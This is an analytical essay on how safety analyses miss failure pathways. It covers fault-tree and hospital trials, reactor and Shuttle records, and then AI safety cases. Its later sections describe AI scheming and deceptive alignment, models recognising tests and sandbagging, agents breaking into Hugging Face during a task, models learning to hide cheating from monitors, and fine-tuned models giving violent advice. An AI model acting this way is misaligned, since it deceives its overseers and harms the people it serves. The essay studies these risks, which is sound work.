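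## How much hazard analyses miss: trials and accident records

Counting the failure pathways missing from a list requires a fuller list to compare it with, and no complete list exists. Researchers have therefore compared lists with deliberately shortened versions, with another team's list, or with past accidents. Others have compared a predicted accident rate with the later record. These comparisons measure different things, so their percentages can't be averaged.

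### Removing branches from a fault tree

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when part of a fault tree is missing. The tree divided the reasons a car might fail to start into six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

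Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe the experiment again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed the full tree to 93 college students and trees with three branches removed to two smaller groups. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Students who allowed for the missing branches should have moved those branches' share of the failures into "other". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience, showing 13 of them the full tree and 16 a shortened one.

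| Group with a shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" they actually gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students should have added 39 percentage points to "other" but added about 6, or 16% of the missing amount. The second group added 28% of it and the mechanics 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics allowed for much more of the missing share than the students who saw the same tree. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because there were so few mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence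 in Judgment*, a later study, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still didn't adjust completely, which fits the milder reading.

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree judged that cars would fail to start less often overall. This result is more worrying for readers of safety cases, because leaving out causes made the whole system look more reliable.

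Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations: people find it harder to think of causes they can't see (availability), they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes (credibility). Which explanation is right affects how much the experiment tells us about omissions. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system may reasonably count a bad connection there as a battery problem, which means they classified the cause differently rather than overlooked it.

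The researchers judged the answers against their own full tree and other participants' estimates, and nobody checked either against repair records. The participants were also judging a list that someone else had made, as a reviewer does, so the experiment is evidence about how well people notice gaps, not about how many gaps a typical analysis has. A professional reviewer has more time than a student in an experiment, and may have been told to look for what is missing.

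### Two hospital teams and the same two drugs

Researchers can give two teams the same task to find out how many failures analysts overlook. In 2009 two teams at different hospitals in one English health service trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

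Each team had therefore missed 33 of the 50 failures that the other found, or 66%. The method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough total:

**50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147 possible failures**

The teams had found 83 between them, which would leave about 64 that neither had listed. This estimate could be too low, because staff from the same trust probably share some blind spots. But it could also be too high, because two teams may describe one failure in different words or at different levels of detail, which would make the overlap look too small.

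*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compares the lists with real incidents recorded in the trust's database from January 2006 to January 2009. That period included 52 incidents involving the two drugs, and 22 of them fell within the scope of the analysis. The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of these and missed the other nine, or 41%. With only 22 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 23% to 61%.

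Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. In the other two, a doctor had prescribed the drug by the wrong route. Two entries missing from the hazard analysis therefore account for all nine incidents, and a third missing entry, for some rare mistake, might have accounted for none. The share of incidents an analysis misses will differ from the share of failure types it misses, even when both are calculated from the same data.

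The database is also incomplete, because staff don't report every mistake. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to recur at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or the staff may have reported only a few of the mistakes they saw. The reported incidents that matched the teams' lists had caused little or no harm, so we can infer little from the 41% about rare, deadly errors.

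Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 staff outside the teams to comment on the results. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One of them pointed out important steps that both teams had missed, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. The researchers concluded that FMEA teams probably need sources of information beyond their own experience. The incident database would have been an obvious source, since it already contained the omitted doses.

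### Several teams and one ammonia plant

Chemical engineers have run larger comparisons of this kind. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the first in 1988–90, using an ammonia installation. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, the installation had a sea terminal, a tank for 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia, a pipeline and pressurised storage. Technica, one of the participants, proposed to analyse the installation twice with the same software, once with mostly default settings and once in detail. This was useful because it could separate the effect of extra effort from the effect of having different analysts.

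In the second exercise, ASSURANCE, seven teams analysed another ammonia store with refrigerated and pressurised tanks. According to *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, the partners also worked through a series of smaller case studies to trace disagreements to particular stages of the analysis. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report large differences in the teams' estimates of both frequencies and consequences. Teams that ranked accidents by probability still largely agreed on which ones mattered most, but ranking them by consequences alone could lead to quite different conclusions.

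The organisers had no definitive list of the plant's possible accidents, so they could only compare the teams with one another. Ammonia storage is also a familiar hazard, with decades of accident reports. Agreement among the seven teams is some reassurance that they found the main accidents, but it wouldn't show that they had found an unusual one, since they may all have missed it.

### Testing methods against accidents that happened

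The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include electricity companies, compared hazard analysis methods by applying them to systems that had already gone wrong. Its members had complained that traditional failure analysis worked less well than they wanted for digital control systems. The EPRI team presented its results to a subcommittee of American reactor safety advisers in September 2013, as recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

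One case concerned the pumps that circulate cooling water through a power plant's condenser. The plant could run at full power only with four of them working. Analysts with about 30 years' experience carried out an FMEA but did not list the failure of a backplane, the board that connects the electronic modules in a cabinet. A fault tree then showed, to the team's surprise, that losing certain pairs of control components could stop too many pumps despite the system's redundancy. Finally, a facilitator from Rolls-Royce led the team through a HAZOP, and they identified the backplane failure when they asked what would happen if there were no signal between cabinets.

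In the real event, technicians were replacing a failed communication module when they dropped a screw, which short-circuited the backplane and disabled the other module. The plant lost too many pumps and shut down.

HAZOP did better, but the conditions of the comparison favoured it. The team tried HAZOP after the FMEA and the fault tree, when they already had a strong clue from the fault tree and were looking for a method that would find the reported event. They also had expert help with HAZOP. Bruce Geddes, who presented the case, said the analysts could and should have included the backplane in the FMEA. They might have found the problem by doing the FMEA a second time.

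At the meeting, subcommittee member John Stetkar noticed that a table of failure modes in EPRI's worked example left out the chance that valves beside idle pumps might open unprompted and divert the water. The analyst who had built the fault tree believed that the tree included this failure, but couldn't explain why the table didn't. Another member, Dennis Bley, said that the table covered only three main components, so readers would expect it to be complete. Stetkar worried that engineers would copy the example, including the omission.

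EPRI's other case is better known because it was a blind test, in which the analysts did not know what had happened. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes it as a study of which methods could identify the accident. The accident involved a reactor's high-pressure coolant injection system, in which a steam turbine drives an emergency pump, and no component had failed. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, reports that STPA identified the problem. The analysts noted that it would be dangerous for the controller to open the turbine's governor valve further when the turbine was already running too fast. One cause they listed was that the signal enabling the controller might arrive too late.

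That is a success for STPA, and the blinding makes it more convincing than the HAZOP result. But one accident isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and taught the method to the EPRI team, so he was an unusually skilled user. His slide lists 14 possible causes for a single dangerous command. A longer list is more likely to include the right cause, but it also leaves more wrong ones to check. A fair comparison would count false alarms and hours of work as well as hits.

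*An STPA Primer* (2013) claims that STPA finds all the causes that other methods find, and more. But in a later presentation summarised by NRC, EPRI's team compared six approaches, concluded that none was sufficient alone, and recommended combining event trees, two kinds of FMEA and STPA. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for Finland's nuclear industry, found that experience with STPA had been very positive and that it had exposed faults that traditional methods missed. Such reports probably overstate the benefits of any new method, because engineers have more reason to publish a comparison when the new method finds something.

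Language models are harder to test in this way than people are. A model may have been trained on the published investigation of an old accident, and would then be recalling the findings instead of analysing the system. Researchers could avoid this by using an unpublished incident or a newly designed system, but for a new system they would again have no true list of hazards to compare against.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

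Accident records avoid some of these problems, because accidents happen whether or not an analyst listed them. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American nuclear power plants. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, we would expect 0.73 core melts in that time. Severe core damage occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima. This record may or may not refute the prediction, depending on how we count the accidents. The last column of the table assumes that accidents happen independently at the predicted rate.

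| What we count | Reactor-years | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reactors, worldwide | 14,500 | 0.73 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Accidents, worldwide | 14,500 | 0.73 | 3 | 1 in 27 |
| Accidents, United States only | about 3,600 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 in 6 |

The first row overstates the case against the study because it counts the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami caused them all. The second row counts Fukushima as one accident but still includes Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the American analysts had not assessed. The third row leaves only Three Mile Island, and one accident is too few to reject the prediction. On the other hand, none of the rows includes accidents at small early reactors such as Fermi 1.

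The stopping date also matters, because a count that ends just after an accident tends to give too high a rate. The world total has since passed 20,000 reactor-years without another core melt. At the predicted rate, three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have about a 1 in 12 chance, which is much weaker evidence against that rate than 1 in 27.

A review committee appointed by the NRC had already written of the study in 1978 that "we are certain that the error bands are understated", though it couldn't say by how much. Slovic and colleagues point out that the study set its error bands by a procedure that had made people overconfident in psychological experiments. They also describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of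 containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

Even a clear difference between predicted and observed rates would not show how much of the difference came from missing pathways. Three Mile Island began with a fairly small loss of coolant that operators misunderstood. The Reactor Safety Study had already identified small leaks and human error as important, so the analysts' estimates are more open to criticism here than their list of pathways. At Fukushima, a single flood disabled safeguards at several reactors, which is closer to an omission, at least for analysts who assessed each reactor separately.

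Accident records can still provide a useful starting point where nobody has made a prediction. Slovic and colleagues note that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam. After the Teton Dam failed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed its engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the problems that arose during construction. An engineer who claims a much lower risk for a new dam should have to explain what makes it safer than earlier ones.

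### The Space Shuttle and NASA's margin

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000.

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA's analysts worked backwards from their latest risk model, removing the improvements that engineers had made over the years. They estimated that the early flights had carried a risk of roughly 1 in 10 and the last ones about 1 in 90. Measured against the early-flight estimate, the managers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about 10,000 and the engineers by a factor of about 10. How badly experts underestimated the Shuttle's risk therefore depends on which experts are meant.

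The flight record is enough to rule out the managers' estimate, but not to choose between the two higher ones. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance of any loss in 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been 22%. At NASA's 1 in 10, the chance of losing no more than one Shuttle would have been 27%. NASA's figure therefore depends mostly on its model rather than on the flight record.

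Both Shuttle accidents came from dangers that were at least partly known. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the booster rockets before Challenger, and insulating foam had struck the spacecraft many times before Columbia. As with Nimrod, people knew about the hazard but underestimated it. The Shuttle accidents are therefore strong evidence that organisations underrate known dangers, but weaker evidence about dangers nobody has listed.

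NASA's safety specialists treat these problems together, as "unknown and underappreciated" risks. They propose leaving a margin for them when checking whether a spacecraft meets its safety target, with a larger margin for new and complex systems. The calculation is simple:

**limit for calculated risk = tolerable total risk ÷ (1 + uncounted risk ÷ calculated risk)**

Suppose NASA would tolerate a total risk of 1 in 200 per flight. If analysts expect the uncounted risk to be as large as the calculated risk, the calculated risk must be below 1 in 400. If they expect the uncounted risk to be four times as large, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000.

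The ratio has to come from older systems whose early risks became clearer over many flights. It may be a poor guide to a system that works differently, and if the new system flies only a few times, those flights may never provide enough evidence to correct the ratio. A larger margin also doesn't help designers identify which danger to fix.

### Why no general omission rate follows

People who know a system well leave out things that other people, or existing records, can supply. The hospital teams overlooked omitted doses, EPRI's analysts missed the backplane, and the mechanics underestimated the causes missing from the tree. Most of the omissions in these trials were ordinary, and a second list or a search of the incident log could have caught many of them.

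Expressing the share of missed hazards as a single percentage would require an agreed way to count them. A team that lists "patient gets the wrong amount of drug" has covered an omitted dose, while a team that lists each mistake separately may have missed it. The first team would have a lower omission rate, although its vague entry might not lead anyone to add a safeguard. In EPRI's cases, the researchers chose systems that had already had an accident, so a method's success on them may differ from its success on a typical system.

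The number of omissions is also a poor measure of the danger they pose. Charles Brown, who chaired the 2013 meeting, recalled that he had never seen software delivered without errors, however long engineers tested it, yet the systems worked satisfactorily. Most missing entries may be similarly harmless. The risk depends on whether any of the few others can defeat the main safeguards, and none of these trials included enough serious accidents to measure that.

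An operator can still estimate how much its own hazard analysis misses by having two teams list hazards separately, at the same level of detail. The teams would agree beforehand which entries count as the same, and the operator would then check both lists against a log of incidents that neither team has seen. The result would apply only to that system and to the kinds of incident in the log. If the teams had missed 41% of the incidents, the operator would have good reason to keep looking for hazards before relying on a calculated risk of one in a million.

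## The failure pathways assumed in AI safety cases

Developers of frontier AI can compare two teams' lists of hazards, as the hospital study did, but they have no log of catastrophes to check the lists against. Their safety cases depend on failure pathways that people have imagined and can only partly test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls much of this analysis "pre-harm" because analysts have to infer how bad an accident would be without having seen one.

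Few of the published documents are finished safety cases. Feakins and colleagues list 13 illustrative documents from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), AI developers and research groups. The documents are proposals, sketches, templates and company policies, and none of the research had been formally peer reviewed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It did not count companies that build products on someone else's model as developers, although those companies often decide which tools and data the model can access.

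AI researchers usually call a failure pathway a "threat model" or "risk model". The pathways in an AI safety case depend heavily on the kind of argument the developer wants to make.

### Three arguments and their pathways

A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. The usual pathway starts with someone who wants to build a weapon or attack a computer network but lacks a skill. The model supplies the skill, and the attack follows. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot supply the skill. This assumes that testers chose the right tasks and drew out the model's best performance, and that the model will not become more capable after release. Lee and colleagues doubt the last assumption, because a model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request, further training or the software around it.

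If the model does have the skill, the developer can argue that safeguards prevent misuse. The attacker asks for help, the model refuses, a filter blocks any harmful answer that gets through, and staff close the account. In a 2025 example by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer pays testers to get past the safeguards, measures how much effort they need, and estimates how many real attackers would give up. This assumes that attackers have to get past the safeguards. Someone who steals the model's files can avoid the filter, and someone who splits a project into harmless-looking questions may give the filter nothing to block.

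Feakins and colleagues illustrate the safeguards argument with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model learned about these weapons from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, and then trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Each step reduces the risk left by the one before. But training on ratings can make a model flatter its users, and the developer may decide to accept that. Like the trisodium phosphate in reactor sumps, this safeguard has a side effect that needs analysis. The two training methods also act on the same model, so one cleverly phrased request might defeat both.

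The developer can also argue that the model would not cause harm even if it could. The failure pathway here starts inside the model and is called deceptive alignment: training gives the model a goal that nobody intended, and it behaves well during testing but pursues the goal once it has more freedom. Developers can offer evidence against this from tests for deception, studies of the model's internal workings and results from training. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%.

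That reduction counts for much less if the model can tell when it is being tested. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for training advise developers to track this ability and set limits on it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The rate also comes from test situations, so estimating the number of real incidents from it requires knowing how often ordinary work resembles the tests.

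| Argument | Assumed pathway | Other routes the developer has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | An attacker gets a missing skill from the model | Better prompts, tools or later training bring the skill out |
| Safeguards prevent misuse | An attacker asks for help and gets past the filters | Stolen model files; harmless-looking requests that add up |
| The model's behaviour can be trusted | The model hides an unintended goal and acts on it later | The model recognises tests; harm comes from an honest mistake |

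The last entry in the table matters because a model could cause an accident without hiding anything. It might misunderstand an instruction, or follow one exactly in a situation its user had not foreseen. A safety case built around deception would barely cover either. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's promise to make an "affirmative case" that identifies "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals". Anthropic's staff would have to decide which risks those are, and the promise does not cover accidents that involve no misaligned goal.

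### A cyber inability case, claim by claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out claims, arguments and evidence separately. A developer using the template identifies risk models, derives test tasks from them, decides how to run the tests and connects the results to the main claim. The outline below follows that order, but its wording and numbering, and all the details that follow, are a simplified illustration.

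```
1. The model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk
     |-- 2. The list of pathways covers the attacks that matter
     |-- 3. Every listed pathway needs a skill the model lacks
           |-- 4. The test tasks represent that skill
           |-- 5. The tests drew out the model's full ability
           |-- 6. The model failed the tests
```

**Claim 1** can't be checked until somebody defines "unacceptable". A nuclear safety analysis defines it largely by a figure such as 25 rem at the site boundary. An AI developer usually has to choose its own standard.

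An omission does the most damage in **Claim 2**. Suppose the developer lists three pathways: a beginner uses the model to attack a small company, a criminal group uses it to work faster, and an expert uses it to invent a new kind of attack. All three start with a person who wants to attack something. The list leaves out an AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative while trying to finish a task. OpenAI's agents did roughly this to the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

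Feakins and colleagues quote a claim from the published template, "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". They object that the template attaches evidence directly to this claim, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. The omission matters because an argument would have to address a weakness in the evidence. Testers can only set tasks that somebody has devised, so a model's failure at those tasks is weak evidence that it couldn't help invent a new kind of attack.

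**Claim 3** assumes that an attacker can't obtain a skill the model lacks from elsewhere. An attack might require finding a weakness, writing a program that exploits it and staying hidden afterwards. A model that can do only the first two will fail a test of the whole attack, but it could be very useful to someone who already knows how to stay hidden.

**Claim 4** is about how a test differs from the real task. Security puzzles are convenient tests because they have definite answers that a computer can mark. A puzzle can be easier than the attack it represents because real networks have defenders who may notice an intruder, but it can also be harder because real networks have careless staff and old software.

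**Claim 5** resembles the assumption behind the nail test on the Boeing 787 battery, which GS Yuasa ran on a cool battery with an ungrounded case. Testing a model with poor instructions, little time or no tools may also give a reassuring result that doesn't hold when people use it.

**Claim 6** looks the firmest, but a failure in testing is also less informative than it seems. Suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that it fails all of 300 test attempts is:

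**0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74**

The developer would therefore have about a three in four chance of seeing no successes. If people made 10,000 attempts after release, they could expect about ten successes.

Even if the results for claim 6 are faultless, the conclusion still depends on the other claims. If claims 2 to 5 each have a 90% chance of being true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, a false claim means that the argument no longer supports the low risk estimate, and the developer needs some other reason to believe it. It doesn't mean that the model is dangerous.

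Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* described OpenAI tightening its controls in August 2026. Once a model has a dangerous skill, its developer has to depend on safeguards or on the model's behaviour, and the safety case has to list different failure pathways.

### What takes the place of a release estimate

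A nuclear analyst can estimate a release in grams by multiplying five factors. The factors may be wrong, as they were at WIPP, but many of them come from experiments. AI developers have no equivalent formula, so they use capability thresholds, estimates of added risk, or a judgement about likelihood and harm.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could introduce new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. An internal committee recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another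 version of the framework.

The capability thresholds work like the radiation doses that determine which safeguards a nuclear facility needs, except that "could introduce new pathways" is a description rather than a quantity. Feakins and colleagues compare the thresholds with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to set how reliable a safeguard must be. Engineers first assess the risk, then work out how far the safeguard must reduce it. For a safeguard that acts only when needed, the lowest level requires at least a tenfold reduction and the highest at least a 10,000-fold reduction. "Sufficiently minimised" doesn't commit a developer to any such figure. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels, but an outsider can at least check whether a safeguard meets one.

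OpenAI has since suggested a more measurable threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests:

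**perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gave to the word that came next**

A model that gives the correct word a probability of one in four, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower score. The measure helps with the problem of omitted pathways because a company could apply it without listing any ways the model could cause harm. But it doesn't show which safeguards the model needs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

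A developer may instead estimate the added risk:

**added risk = risk with the model − risk without it**

This question is reasonable, since a model that only repeats what a search engine provides may make little difference, but the answer is hard to measure. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help and 8 succeed, while 5 of another 40 succeed without it. The difference is 7.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower with the model to 24 points higher. The developer could truthfully report no significant effect, even though the model might have almost tripled the success rate.

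Lee and colleagues also point out that developers often compare an AI system with people or older software whose safety nobody formally certified, so "no worse than before" may be a low standard. The standard can also loosen over time if developers compare each model with the previous one. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together make it about 2.6 times as high, although no single increase would look large.

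The third substitute is the ordinary definition of risk:

**expected harm = likelihood × severity**

For a pathway that could kill a million people, a likelihood of one in 1,000 gives 1,000 expected deaths, and a likelihood of one in a million gives one. No accident record can show which likelihood is closer to the truth. Feakins and colleagues note that an existential catastrophe seems to have infinite severity, so even a negligible chance of one would make the expected harm infinite and rule out every model. British safety law offers a way around this by requiring operators to reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer can use this rule to decide when to stop, but it doesn't measure the remaining risk.

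Most published AI safety cases rely on qualitative reasoning rather than numbers. Feakins and colleagues accept this as legitimate and suspect that many quantitative methods from other industries won't work for frontier AI. Inventing precise probabilities would not improve these cases. But without numbers, readers have no figures to compare, like the 0.00054 and 0.07 that allowed the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to notice that four facilities were treating similar drums differently.

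### Critics who find the lists too narrow

Feakins and colleagues object to the focus on catastrophe. One influential framework covers harms involving billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal, which might cause harm on any scale, becomes a hazard only when analysts can foresee enough deaths. A safety engineer would normally list the fault first and then estimate how severe its effects could be. Analysts who begin with catastrophes may leave out smaller harms, and so overlook minor incidents that could show how a larger accident might start.

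They also want the list to cover decisions made long before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of choices engineers made throughout the design, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. For an AI model, these choices might include filtering weapons research out of the training data, or rejecting a design whose reasoning people can't read. A safety case that starts with a finished model can't include these choices as evidence of safety or reveal that nobody made them.

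Their alternative shows how hard it is to cover hazards broadly. Its top claim is also about catastrophic impact, but it works through only two hazards, weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment. They present these as examples out of many, so the narrow coverage doesn't contradict their argument, but they have not yet shown what a complete list would look like.

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, argue that AI systems are a poor fit for traditional safety cases, which rely on known failure modes, stable designs and clear boundaries. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Suppliers can also update a model without notice, so a company's safety case may describe a model it no longer uses. The researchers add that current practice rarely records how developers discover new failure modes, although each discovery changes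 what the safety case has to cover.

The engineers Bloomfield and Rushby traced modern aircraft accidents to hazards that the safety requirements did not deal with. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they also worry that AI developers define the system too narrowly and say too little about which risks are tolerable. A boundary drawn around the model excludes the people who rely on it, the programs it can run and the other AI systems it exchanges messages with. The analysis would therefore leave out any harmful interaction with them before anyone had listed a hazard.

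Many safety cases concentrate on misuse, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude from a literature review, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems connected to it. Researchers have published many catalogues of AI harms, which could serve the same purpose as the shared lists used for nuclear waste repositories. Ziosi and colleagues caution that their survey isn't exhaustive, and that areas where they found few problems may just be poorly explored.

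OpenAI's 2025 framework limits the risks it tracks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either sudden or irreversible. Three categories qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI set aside five others, including nuclear and radiological risks and a model's ability to copy itself, for further research until it had better threat models and tests. It removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

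Such a list makes sense because a company that tracked every conceivable harm might test none of them well, and a rule is hard to enforce if no one can measure compliance. But requiring a danger to be "measurable" can exclude it from a safety analysis simply because people understand it poorly. The research group also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model that did this in a biology test could appear to lack a dangerous skill. Analysts who study sandbagging and biology separately could therefore make the same kind of mistake as the evaluators in Idaho, who screened substances one at a time.

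Other critics think that safety cases are the wrong document to ask for. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should publish risk reports instead. His criticism resembles Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so it should already contain much of what he wants. Developers writing a risk report would not have to defend a conclusion, but they would still need to think of the failure pathways.

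### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports "novel failures" that tests before deployment had not captured. They occurred during limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. A safety case should change in the same way when someone finds a missing pathway, although OpenAI found this one only after the model had failed in use.

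On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out what a safety case for training might contain. OpenAI now believed developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This is a fair description of the difficulty and is close to Lee and colleagues' criticism. Because of that complexity, a company may also have to decide whether to continue a training run before it knows which hazards the run will create.

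The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express. For example, developers should attack their own containment systems to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and penalise models that cheat in training. The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether the plan would be enough, but that carrying it out in full would be a great improvement on current practice.

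By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside customers get it. The company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model's behaviour, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains access to more systems. This approach is broader than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose risk assessment covers models released to the public but only some of those used internally.

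OpenAI argues that several layers of protection reduce its dependence on any one of them, and after the Hugging Face break-in it no longer wants to rely on containment alone. Such layers can help against a failure pathway that nobody has listed, as the filters at WIPP did, but they help less if one cause can weaken several of them. For instance, OpenAI's monitors work better when a model writes down its intention to cheat. If automated graders could see that reasoning during training and penalise it, the model might learn to cheat without writing down its intention. The monitors would then miss the cheating, and the developer would have less reason to doubt the model's alignment. OpenAI's guidelines therefore advise developers to hide the reasoning from the graders.

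## Experiments and incidents in which AI systems interacted in unmodelled ways

OpenAI's advice to hide a model's reasoning from automated graders addresses an interaction between training and monitoring. Researchers have produced other interactions in experiments, where they can change one condition at a time. Companies have discovered some through accidents, including one involving a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 and one involving OpenAI's agents in 2026.

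### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often adapt a finished model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A company that fine-tunes a model to write code might retest its coding and rely on the original safety case for everything else. That is reasonable only if the fine-tuning doesn't affect how the model behaves outside coding.

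Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. According to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the training data presented insecure code as educational. The second result suggests that the code's apparent purpose matters as well as its flaws.

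*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it misaligned on a set of 44 test questions, while training it on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on people to spot bad training data, because subtle errors are harder to notice.

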